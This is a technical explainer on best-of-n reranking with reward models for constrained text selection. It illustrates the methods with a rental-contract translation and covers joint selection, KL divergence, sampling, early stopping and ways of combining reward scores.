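# Choosing among sampled texts with reward models under hard constraints

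## The problem and its vocabulary

Reranking, or best-of-n sampling, improves the text a language model produces without retraining the model. A system samples several versions of a text, scores each with a second model, and returns the one with the highest score. Developers use it to translate documents, answer questions, and select good examples from machine-written training data. Often the text must also obey fixed rules, such as staying under a length limit, following a glossary, or containing nothing dangerous. When the text is long, a system may sample versions of every sentence and then assemble one document from them, which the rules make difficult.

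Suppose a company wants to translate a 20-sentence German rental contract into English. A language model translates each sentence 16 times, with some randomness so that the versions differ, and a quality model scores all 320 versions. The finished translation may have at most 400 words and must use the same word for *Mieter* throughout, either "tenant" or "lessee".

A *unit* is the piece of text for which the system samples alternatives. Here it is a sentence; in other systems it is a passage or a whole response. Each sampled version is a *candidate*, and the 16 candidates for one sentence make up its *candidate pool*. There are n candidates per unit and m units, so here n = 16 and m = 20. The *reference model* is the language model that writes the candidates. It is unrelated to reference translations, the human translations that evaluators use as an answer key. The word limit and the term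 rule are *hard constraints*, which every returned text must meet, however high its score. If the company instead deducted 0.01 points for each excess word, a high enough score elsewhere could outweigh the deduction, and the system could return a text over the limit.

### What the scores are

A *reward model* is a learned model that gives a text a score meant to predict human preference or quality. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, since people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number r, and adjust the model until its numbers account for the annotators' choices as well as possible. The Bradley-Terry formula links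 the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Annotators split evenly between two texts with equal scores. If one text scores 1 point higher, 73% of annotators prefer it, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% do.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons cannot fix a zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every candidate for one sentence leaves the predictions unchanged. Such shifts don't affect how a system ranks a single pool. They also don't affect which candidates it chooses when it adds up scores over a document, because it takes exactly one candidate from each pool and the shifts therefore add the same total to every possible selection. But a rule like "reject anything below 0.8" has no fixed meaning under a model trained only on comparisons.

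Selection maximises the *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the quality we want, the *true reward*. In the example, the true reward is what a careful bilingual lawyer would think of the translation. Asking the lawyer about 320 candidates would be too expensive, so we use a proxy. Because human judgements were also too expensive for their experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They called its output the "gold" reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels, so that they could measure both proxy and gold rewards. When selection on the proxy becomes strong enough, true reward can level off or fall, a failure known as over-optimisation.

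The gap between proxy and truth also appears outside the laboratory. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs a competition in which automatic metrics and then human annotators rate the entries. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the automatic scores for all but one language pair, but the human annotators placed it considerably below the top systems.

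### Why the best sentences do not make the best document

*Best-of-n* means sampling n candidates and returning the one with the highest proxy reward. The obvious plan for the rental contract is to run best-of-16 on each sentence and join up the 20 winners. With invented scores, here is what can happen in two neighbouring sentences that both mention the *Mieter*:

| Sentence | Best candidate with "tenant" | Best candidate with "lessee" |
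|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Selecting the best version of each sentence separately gives "lessee" in sentence 4 and "tenant" in sentence 5, which scores 1.76 in total but breaks the term rule. Selecting from left to right under the rule lowers the total to 1.66, because choosing "lessee" in sentence 4 forces the same term in sentence 5. The best permitted pair uses "tenant" twice and scores 1.75. Finding it requires choosing the second-best version of sentence 4 so that the best version of sentence 5 is allowed.

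The word limit causes a different problem. Suppose the 20 winners total 420 words, which is 20 over the limit. Each is a good sentence, and no single one causes the excess. Swapping in a shorter candidate might save five words in either of two sentences, but lower the reward by 0.02 in one and by 0.20 in the other. A system that looks at one sentence at a time cannot tell which swap loses less reward.

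Both difficulties are forms of *coupling*: a rule or a score term makes the best choice for one unit depend on the choice for another. *Joint selection* deals with it by choosing one candidate for every unit at once. Write k₁ for the number of the candidate chosen for the first unit, k₂ for the second, and so on up to kₘ. Write rᵢ(kᵢ) for the proxy reward of the candidate chosen for unit i. The general problem is then:

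maximise r₁(k₁) + r₂(k₂) + … + rₘ(kₘ) + D(k₁, …, kₘ), subject to (k₁, …, kₘ) ∈ F

D is an optional score for the whole document, such as a model's rating of how well the assembled text flows. F is the *feasible set*, the combinations that meet all hard constraints. If D is absent and each constraint applies to a single unit ("no sentence over 40 words"), the problem splits into m smaller ones and the obvious plan works.

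*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) gives the rule for one such small problem. The rule is to discard the candidates that fail the check and return the highest-scoring one left, or nothing if all fail. The paper's check is a learned safety model, which can be wrong, whereas a word count is exact.

With coupling, the feasible set can be empty even when every pool is full of decent sentences. Under a 400-word limit, this happens if the shortest candidates from the 20 pools add up to 401 words. The feasible set can also be enormous, because 16 candidates for each of 20 sentences allow 16²⁰ combinations, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 38 million years, so practical methods exploit the structure of the rules instead of listing combinations.

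Twenty sentences is also an ordinary length. The WMT25 competition supplied whole documents as source texts, and its English news articles averaged 26 sentences each. Kocmi and colleagues also found that the best systems still struggled with specialised terminology in some language pairs, a fault that a term rule is meant to catch.

### Two lines of work

Reranking is older than large language models. Decades ago, speech recognition systems used a fast recogniser to produce a list of the n most likely transcripts, called an "n-best list", and a slower, better language model to rescore it. Translation researchers adopted the same design. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods that now dominate in translation. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which it traces to work by Kumar and Byrne in 2004, picks the candidate most similar on average to the other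 samples, under some similarity metric. *Quality estimation* reranking, which it credits to Fernandes and colleagues in 2022, uses a learned model to score each candidate against the source sentence and needs no human translation for comparison. Both methods are used because a translation model's own probabilities correlate poorly with translation quality, so its most likely output is often not the best one.

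The other line of work comes from AI alignment, the effort to make language models behave as people want. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and in 2021 Nakano and colleagues did the same for answers to questions. Developers can use such a model to retrain the language model by reinforcement learning so that it earns higher scores, or they can leave the language model unchanged, sample n responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues treat "best-of-n", "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as names for the second option, which suggests that the two communities had arrived at the same method.

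Translation researchers have traditionally scored individual sentences with tools built for translation, while alignment researchers score whole responses with a model of general human preference. In its standard form, neither method handles coupling, because each selects for one source text or prompt at a time.

### Where developers use it now

According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions used reranking, either to choose the output or to build training data.

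*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of choosing among outputs. The University of Amsterdam team produced eight translations of each document with Gemini 3.5 Flash and eight more with GPT-5.4. They then had a language model compare candidates in pairs, in both orders, and counted the wins. Choosing among whole documents removes coupling between sentences, because each candidate is already one continuous translation, and a system can check its length or terms directly. But it leaves only 16 options, while mixing sentences from the candidates would give 16²⁰ for a 20-sentence document. A good translation with one bad sentence also has to be accepted or rejected whole.

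AI companies have also applied sampling and selection to reasoning. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on experiments in which it sampled several independent chains of thought and selected one by majority vote, a second model's check, or a learned scoring function.

A method for choosing outputs needs little change to choose training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code for both. The code samples 16 responses, scores them and takes the top one, but for training data it keeps that response only if its score clears a threshold. In its *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) describes sampling 128 translations per source text from Gemini 2.5 Flash and selecting the best with MetricX, a quality estimation model. A further filter removed badly formatted or erroneous output.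 The source texts included both single sentences and passages of up to 512 tokens (word fragments), because the team wanted the trained model to handle both.

A reward model's errors can pass into any model trained on its selections. *C2* (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick one, and fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on the picks. When only the reward model was changed, from a baseline to the paper's own, the fine-tuned model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat quality, rose slightly, from 39.3% to 41.3%.

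Some pipelines use a hard constraint and no ranking. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks through three agent programs. They kept a run only if its result passed every automated test, and trained a smaller model on the remaining 40,820 runs.

### How far selection moves the output

Picking the best of 1,000 texts changes what a system tends to write more than picking the best of 16 does. The usual measure of this change is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) from the reference model. It is the average, over the texts the system returns, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each text is with selection than without it. The result is measured in nats. Zero nats means that selection has changed nothing, and one nat means that the returned texts are typically about 2.7 times likelier than they would be without selection.

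For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose we rank everything the reference model might write by proxy reward, and let u be the share of its output that scores below a given text. Under plain sampling, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n independent draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the returned texts gives the formula. The first term is an upper bound, since n draws can make no text more than n times likelier, and the second term accounts for most returned texts ranking a little below the very top.

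The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. It grows so slowly that Gao and colleagues, who went up to 60,000 candidates, reached only about 10 nats.

The formula is an upper bound, although many papers quote it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and Mroueh (2024) derives it by another route in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The true value is smaller when scores can tie, mainly because the model has sampled the same text twice. For example, suppose a model can write only two texts, one good and one bad, with equal probability. Drawing more samples can at most double the probability of the good text, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

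Beirami and colleagues also limit how far the formula can overshoot. If no single text has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 that is 480δ, which is negligible for a long passage that the model would rarely write the same way twice. For a four-word sentence with one obvious translation, the bound is too loose to be useful, and the formula may be far too high. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to the Amsterdam team's candidates, because the model wrote each new translation as a revision of the last.

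When a document's sentences are sampled and selected separately, their divergences add up. Best-of-16 on each of the contract's 20 sentences moves the document by up to 37 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for choosing among 16 complete translations, although the model writes about the same number of words in both cases. These figures do not translate directly into risk, since Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. But sentence-level selection does allow the reward model's scores, including mistaken ones, to influence the text at 20 separate points.

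## Sampling the candidates

A reranker can only return a text that the reference model has written. If all 16 versions of a sentence are bad, the reranker returns a bad one even with a perfect reward model. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the pool contains at least one good candidate. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of being good, independently of the others. A pool of 16 then contains a good one 56% of the time, and a pool of 100 more than 99% of the time. The reward model still has to identify the good candidate, and experiments suggest that this is the harder part.

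### Coverage against selection

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) measured separately how often a pool of sampled solutions contained a right answer and how often a selection method picked it. They used 441 hard geometry problems, each with one correct numerical answer, sampled 16 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and ran every selection method on the same pools. A single solution was right 24% of the time, but 69% of the pools contained at least one right answer. Picking the solution that a learned verifier scored highest gave the right answer for 37% of problems. This rose to 38% when they summed the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total.

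Increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9% but barely changed accuracy with the summed scores, which went from 37.9% to 38.0%. The verifier did worst when right answers were rare. When exactly one solution in 16 was right, the verifier gave it the top score in 15% of pools, compared with 6% for a random pick. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same pattern with more samples. Coverage eventually passed 95%, but majority voting and two methods based on reward models stopped improving at around 100 samples.

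Coverage also depends on whether a good sample needs sound reasoning or only a right answer. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning behind 195 of the right answers, without telling it which answers were right, and it accepted only 12. It may have been too strict, because about 12% of its rejections concerned facts that the written problem description left unclear. Even so, a pool with many right answers can contain few sound solutions.

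Choosing a translation that is nearly as good as the best of 16 loses little quality, whereas a geometry answer is either right or wrong. The gap between coverage and accuracy in geometry therefore probably overstates how much quality a weak reward model loses on ordinary prose.

### The return on more candidates

If the proxy scores in a pool follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 candidates scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.77 above, and the best of 100 scores 2.51 above. Suppose the scores for a sentence in the rental contract have a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 16 candidates then scores on average about 0.09 higher than one taken at random. The best of 100 scores about 0.13 higher, but requires generating more than six times as many candidates.

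Returns diminish for any score distribution with a finite mean, not only the normal distribution. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) prove in *AdaBoN* that each additional candidate raises the expected best score by no more than the previous one did. This is because a new candidate helps only if it beats the current best, and then only by the difference, while the current best never falls as candidates are added.

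How quickly returns diminish depends on the distribution of scores. Raman and colleagues plotted scores for 12 pairings of language models and reward models and found mostly smooth distributions, some with several peaks and some skewed. If most candidates score just below a ceiling and a few score far lower, gains diminish sooner than they would under a normal distribution. All these gains are in proxy reward, and true reward can rise by less or even fall when n is large.

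### Measuring the return from one pool

A developer choosing n would like to know the winner's average quality for every n from 1 to, say, 64. The direct method is to sample n candidates, pick the winner, and repeat many times, but this is wasteful because each set of n candidates yields only one measurement. *WebGPT* (2021), the question-answering project by Nakano and colleagues, uses a better method: it samples one larger pool of N candidates and averages the winner's quality over every subset of size n.

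Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy score, with rank 1 the lowest. The candidate at rank i wins exactly those subsets in which the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 candidates below it. Its weight in the average is therefore:

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. The lowest candidate ranks higher in none of them, the next in one, the third in two and the top in three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

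Candidates can be ranked by one score and averaged on another. Nakano and colleagues ranked answers with one reward model and averaged the scores of another, trained on separate data, because a winner's score on the model that selected it is likely to be too high. Suppose the four candidates, from lowest to highest proxy score, have second scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70. From this one pool, the estimated quality rises from 0.65 for n = 1 to 0.72 for n = 2 and 0.73 for n = 3, then falls to 0.70 for n = 4.

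The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but it becomes noisy as n approaches N, since there is only one subset at n = N. *WebGPT* reports that the method predicted human preferences well up to n = 64 but would probably be too optimistic for much larger n, where selection would exploit errors that both reward models share. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator for their over-optimisation curves. Under coupling, the system may not select the highest-scoring candidate in a pool, so a developer would have to draw smaller pools at random from the large ones and rerun the joint selection each time.

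### Temperature, beams and duplicates

Language models write one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. *Temperature*, written T, controls how varied the draws are. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose at one point in a sentence a bland word has probability 0.9 and a better word 0.1. The better word's probability drops to 0.012 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.138 at T = 1.2. The chance that at least one of 16 candidates uses the better word is 18% at T = 0.5, 81% at T = 1 and 91% at T = 1.2.

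Higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely, so it tends to lower the average score while widening the spread. Whether this helps depends on n. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the mean by 0.03 and raises the standard deviation by 0.02. Using the normal figures, the expected best score falls by about 0.01 for n = 4, rises slightly for n = 16, and rises by 0.02 for n = 100. Larger pools can use more randomness because the reward model discards most of the bad results. The settings in two recent experiments fit this pattern, although the tasks differ too much to prove it. Yue and Qu used a temperature of 0.8 for 16 candidates, and Chen and colleagues used 1.2 for up to 512.

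Yue and Qu also used *top-p* truncation, which at each step keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, here 0.95, and discards the rest. This removes many unlikely and mostly wrong continuations, but it can also remove good ones. In the example with two words, p = 0.95 keeps both, but p = 0.9 keeps only the bland one, so the better word can't appear in any candidate, however many are sampled.

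*Beam search* is the older alternative to sampling. It extends several partial texts in parallel and, at each step, keeps the few with the highest probability. The finished texts are often near-copies of one another, which leaves a reranker little to choose from. They are also not independent draws, so they don't meet a requirement of both the formal definition of best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) and the normal figures above. Chen and colleagues add that a larger beam search does not just add candidates to those of a smaller one, so a system cannot enlarge the pool gradually and stop when it has enough.

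Sampling produces duplicates when one text is very likely. If a short sentence has an obvious translation with probability 0.3, a pool of 16 contains about five copies of it on average. When a reward model scores each candidate separately, the system can score one copy and skip the rest. Methods that compare candidates with each other use duplicates as evidence. In the geometry experiment, when the right answer appeared at least three times in a pool, summing scores over identical answers was 8 percentage points more accurate than picking the single highest score. When it appeared only once, summing was 10 points less accurate. Removing duplicates before selection would change the result of summing but not the result of picking the highest score.

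### One generating model or several

Different models make different mistakes, so mixing their samples should raise coverage. The University of Amsterdam team did this with Gemini and GPT-5.4. Yue and Qu replaced 4 of 16 solutions from Qwen3-8B with solutions from the older Qwen2.5-7B. Coverage rose from 80.3% to 81.0%, but the accuracy of the best selection method fell from 59.3% to 57.9%. Both differences amount to about one of the 81 problems, so the experiment is too small to show whether mixing helps.

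Using a better model improved accuracy more than sampling a larger pool. On an easier set of hard problems, accuracy was 7 points higher with eight solutions from Qwen3-8B than with 16 from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained for diversity. Doubling the Qwen3-8B pool to 16 added 2 more points.

### Sentences, passages or whole documents

The contract's 320 sentence candidates, 16 for each of its 20 sentences, can form 16²⁰ different documents. Sampling 320 whole documents instead gives only 320 options and requires generating 20 times as many words. Generating as many words as the sentence candidates contain would produce only 16 whole documents.

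The table compares three unit sizes using the same amount of compute, with 16 candidates per unit. The last column gives the expected gain in total proxy reward over a random choice, in standard deviations of a single sentence's score. These figures hold if sentence scores are independent and normally distributed, and no hard constraint interferes.

| Unit | Units per document | Possible documents | Joins between separately sampled texts | Expected gain |
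|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 19 | 35 |
| Passage of five sentences | 4 | 65,536 | 3 | 16 |
| Whole document | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

Selecting individual sentences gains more than selecting whole documents because good and bad sentences partly cancel out within a document, so document totals vary less relative to their size. Even the best of 320 whole documents would gain only about 13.

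The advantage of mixing sentences from different translations depends heavily on the assumption that sentence scores within a document are independent. If the model sometimes misreads the whole contract, every sentence in that translation suffers. Good sentences then tend to appear in the same documents, and mixing gains less. If sentence scores within a document were perfectly correlated, choosing among 16 documents would gain as much as choosing sentence by sentence.

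The last column also leaves out coherence, the main strength of whole-document candidates. A document assembled from separate pools has 19 places where the pronouns, tenses or terms of two adjacent sentences might not match, and a sum of sentence scores doesn't account for any of them. Sampling passages is a reasonable compromise when most references are to something only a sentence or two earlier.

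The prompt partly determines how well separately sampled sentences fit together. If it contains the German contract but none of the English chosen so far, the system can sample all 20 pools at once, and every pool stays usable whichever candidates the system later selects. But a candidate for sentence 5 may then use "lessee" or "they" whether or not that fits the English chosen for sentence 4.

Alternatively, the system can choose sentence 1, add it to the prompt, sample 16 versions of sentence 2, and so on. Each candidate then follows from the actual preceding text. But this takes 20 rounds of generation instead of one, and it makes earlier choices hard to revise. If the system changes sentence 4 after finishing, sentences 5 through 20 will have been written to follow a different text. There are far too many possible combinations of choices to prepare continuations for all of them.

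A compromise is to sample one complete draft and then generate alternatives for each sentence with the rest of the draft in the prompt. The alternatives will tend to share the draft's vocabulary, and the system can still sample all the pools in parallel.

### Spending less on generation

Generating candidates usually takes far longer than scoring them. When Chen and colleagues sampled 512 translations per source text and chose among them by minimum Bayes risk decoding, generation took 53.5 seconds on average and reranking took 1.4. Two existing methods that speed up only the reranking made the whole process at most 5% faster.

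QUIT stops generating candidates when the best score stops changing much. It produces candidates in batches of eight and records the best score after each batch. After eight batches, it compares the highest and lowest of those eight scores. If they differ by at most 0.001, it returns the current best candidate. Otherwise, it starts another round of eight batches, up to a total of 512 candidates. Its developers tested it with three translation models on 19 language pairs. With quality estimation, it stopped after 129 candidates on average and ran 3.4 to 4.1 times faster than generating all 512. With minimum Bayes risk decoding, it stopped after 252 on average and ran 1.5 to 2.7 times faster. The best score takes longer to settle under that method because new candidates change the existing scores. The results were statistically equivalent to using the full pool on most automatic quality metrics,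 but the developers did not report human ratings.

With quality estimation, most of the rule's saving seems to come from using fewer candidates for all sentences, easy or hard. The best score changes only when a new candidate beats all earlier ones, and for independent draws without ties, the chance of that is the same for every score distribution. For example, the best of 128 candidates is among the first 72 with probability 72/128. Applying this to each round predicts that a rule that stops after any round without improvement would use 154 candidates on average, regardless of the sentence's difficulty. Chen and colleagues measured 144 when they set the threshold close to zero. A fixed pool of about 130 candidates might therefore do nearly as well.

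*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) weighs the expected improvement from another sample against a penalty for generating it. If the score distribution is known, the best policy is to sample until a candidate exceeds the score at which the expected improvement from one more candidate equals the penalty. With normally distributed scores and a penalty of 0.01 standard deviations per candidate, this cut-off is 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, and exceeding it takes 38 candidates on average.

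In practice the distribution is unknown and differs between prompts, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper end from the candidates sampled so far. They tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. With a fairly high quality target, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer candidates than sampling a fixed n that reached the same quality.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) saves computation by dropping candidates with low rewards before they are finished. If a system starts 16 responses and drops half of them a quarter of the way through, it generates the equivalent of 10 full responses. It might, however, drop a response that starts poorly but would have ended well. The method can save much more computation on long responses than on single sentences.

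When several prompts share a budget, we must choose which one to sample next. Raman and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, one on which 95% of samples succeed and one on which 5% do. Splitting 50 samples equally gives an average of 1.72 prompts with at least one success. Drawing 10 samples for each prompt first, then using the other 30 on any prompt that still has no success, raises the average to 1.87.

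Their method, AdaBoN, extends this to ordinary reward scores. With five prompts and an average budget of 120 samples each, it first draws 90 for each prompt to estimate that prompt's score distribution. It then assigns the remaining 150 samples one by one to whichever prompt has the largest expected gain. Because it generates in only two rounds, most of the work can still run in parallel. Its total reward beat that of an equal split in 54% to 62% of typical runs, depending on the models, and it performed about as well as an equal split of about 150 samples per prompt. This saves computation but adds little quality, since under the normal model the best of 150 candidates scores less than 0.1 standard deviations above the best of 120.

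The 20 sentences of a contract could share a sampling budget in the same way. However, all these methods evaluate a pool by its highest score, and a document whose sentences depend on each other sometimes needs a candidate other than the top-scoring one. A pool's best score may stop rising before the pool contains a version short enough to bring the contract under 400 words.

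## Scoring with one or several reward models

After sampling 320 candidates for the rental contract, the system has to score them. The available reward models take different amounts of the document as input and score on different scales. Both differences matter when a system adds scores from several models or several sentences.

### What each scorer reads

A standard reward model reads a prompt and a complete response, so its score can reflect terms used inconsistently across the text, but a low score doesn't show which sentence caused it. Step-level reward models score each step of a solution separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests selecting the solution whose worst step scores highest, since that solution is least likely to contain an error.

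Sentence-level quality estimation compares one source sentence with one candidate, but some choices depend on other sentences. To translate the English "it" into German, a translator must choose *er*, *sie* or *es* according to the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. A scorer given only the current sentence then has no basis for the choice. It also can't detect whether the previous sentence of a contract used "tenant" or "lessee". *Document-Level Language Models for Machine Translation* (2023) describes choosing the pronoun by writing out all three versions, scoring each one after the preceding sentences with a language model trained on whole documents, and keeping the highest-scoring one.

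Adding context makes the score for sentence 5 depend on which version of sentence 4 the system chooses, so the scores themselves now couple the two choices. Scoring every pairing of two neighbouring sentences takes 16 × 16 = 256 evaluations instead of 16.

Other scorers read several sentences or a whole document. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on texts translated between English and Japanese, which averaged four sentences. It used the quality estimation model Comet-Kiwi either to score each sentence and average the results or to score the whole text at once. Scoring the whole text worked better with all three translation models. With one of them and 32 candidates, reranking by averaged sentence scores raised the score from a separate language-model judge from 47.4 to 55.6, and reranking by whole-text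 scores raised it to 58.2.

Part of that gap comes from misalignment. A model translating a whole document may merge or split sentences, and the scorer then compares a translation with the wrong source sentence. The gap was smallest for the translation model that keeps sentences aligned. A system that samples each sentence separately avoids this problem because each candidate is tied to its source sentence, though the system still lacks context.

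Comet-Kiwi accepts at most 512 tokens of source and translation combined, and gains from reranking dropped quickly once the source exceeded 256 tokens. One workaround is to score overlapping or adjacent windows of seven sentences and average the results. This can catch mismatches between nearby sentences but misses those between sentences that never share a window, such as sentences 2 and 18.

A language-model judge can read a long document and score it from 0 to 100, but it uses few of those numbers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs it should have separated. Asking it directly which of two responses was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs. The share of the possible gain over random choice rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 very easy pairs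 inflated both figures. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring each response. The number of comparisons also grows quickly in larger pools, since 16 candidates form 120 pairs.

### Why raw scores do not add up

When one reward model is used to choose from one pool, its scores only need to rank the texts correctly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the choice. When scores from several reward models are added together, however, the size of each model's scores affects the result.

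Suppose one model's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within a pool, and another model's fluency scores have a standard deviation of 2. If we add the two scores, fluency decides almost every choice. Even if we cut the weight of fluency to 0.1, its weighted scores still have four times the standard deviation of the accuracy scores.

Developers who train models on several rewards have had the same problem. In *Two is better than one* (2026), adding two rewards before normalising them let one dominate the training signal by roughly a factor of ten and lowered accuracy. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that weights were extremely hard to tune when one reward was a preference score for images and the other a checklist scored in zeros and ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to measure how much each reward contributes to the total, because its weight alone can be misleading.

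Sentences also compete with each other under a shared limit. Suppose the contract has room for the longer version of only one of two sentences. The longer version scores 0.20 higher in a clause about damage and 0.002 higher in a sentence about the moving date, so maximizing the total score gives the extra words to the damage clause. In general, the sentences with the widest spread of scores have the most influence on which candidates are chosen. This is what we want if the spread reflects real differences in quality, but not if the scorer merely reacts more strongly to some kinds of sentence, such as long ones. Without a shared limit, the spread doesn't matter because the system takes the top candidate from every pool.

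There are three common repairs, and each discards some information.

*Centring* subtracts the average score for a pool from each of its candidates. A sum over the document doesn't need centring, because the offsets cancel. Centring removes information about how good one pool is compared with another, which matters when developers select training data across many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on 1,512 human-rated responses to 378 prompts. It kept the 30% with the highest scores, then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. For six reward models, the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Selection by raw scores had beaten random selection by only 0.37 to 0.50 points. The two largest losses came from models trained only on comparisons,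 so their offsets carried useful information even though the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine them.

*Dividing by the standard deviation* of the pool, usually after centring, gives every pool the same spread. *GDPO* (2026), a training method, does this for each reward separately before adding them. The division removes information about how much the choice within each pool matters. If the pools for the damage clause and the moving date each contained only the two versions above, their gaps of 0.20 and 0.002 would become equal. Division would also magnify meaningless differences among near-identical candidates. *What Broke & Why* describes a similar failure between rewards, in which the trained model stopped prioritising correct answers once correctness had the same spread as minor rewards.

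For joint selection, it is probably better to divide each reward model's scores by a single standard deviation, computed over many sentences. This puts the models on a common scale and keeps the differences between sentences. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does something close to this, normalising each of three rewards over the current batch.

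*Ranks* replace the 16 scores in a pool with the numbers 1 to 16. They are not affected by outliers or by any stretching of the scale, but they discard the size of the gaps, so a candidate that wins by 0.001 gets the same credit as one that wins by 0.3.

### Rules for combining rewards

Even when two rewards share a scale, we have to decide how much of one can make up for a lack of the other. Here are four translations of one sentence, with invented scores from 0 to 1:

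| Candidate | Accuracy | Fluency | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The sum selects A, the product selects B and the minimum selects C. *Lexicographic order* compares accuracy first and uses fluency only to break ties, so it selects D. We could also maximise fluency among candidates whose accuracy reaches a threshold. This selects A at a threshold of 0.60, C at 0.75 and B at 0.85.

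Changing the weights in the sum can select A, B or D, but never C. The average of A's and B's scores equals C's score on accuracy and exceeds it on fluency, so at least one of them outscores C as long as fluency has any weight. A small change in the weights can also change the selection, as when raising the weight on accuracy from 50% to 52% switches it from A to B.

The product and the minimum depend on where the scales start. Adding 1 to every fluency score leaves the sum's choice unchanged but moves the minimum's choice from C to D. Adding 1 to every accuracy score moves the product's choice from B to A. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, applying either rule directly to them gives arbitrary results, and two negative scores would have a positive product.

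Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, fix the zero with a reference response that is just good enough. For each quality, they subtract the reference's score from the candidate's and convert the difference into the probability that annotators would prefer the candidate. They then add the logarithms:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

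Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements on the two qualities are independent for a given text, the product is the probability that the text is good on both.

In their example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores of each response, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39, so the second response's strength fully offsets its weakness. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, which favours the balanced response. The transformation also gives less credit for improving a sentence that is already good. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 points to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one. In reinforcement learning experiments, models trained on the transformed sum improved more on helpfulness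 and harmlessness together than those trained on the raw sum.

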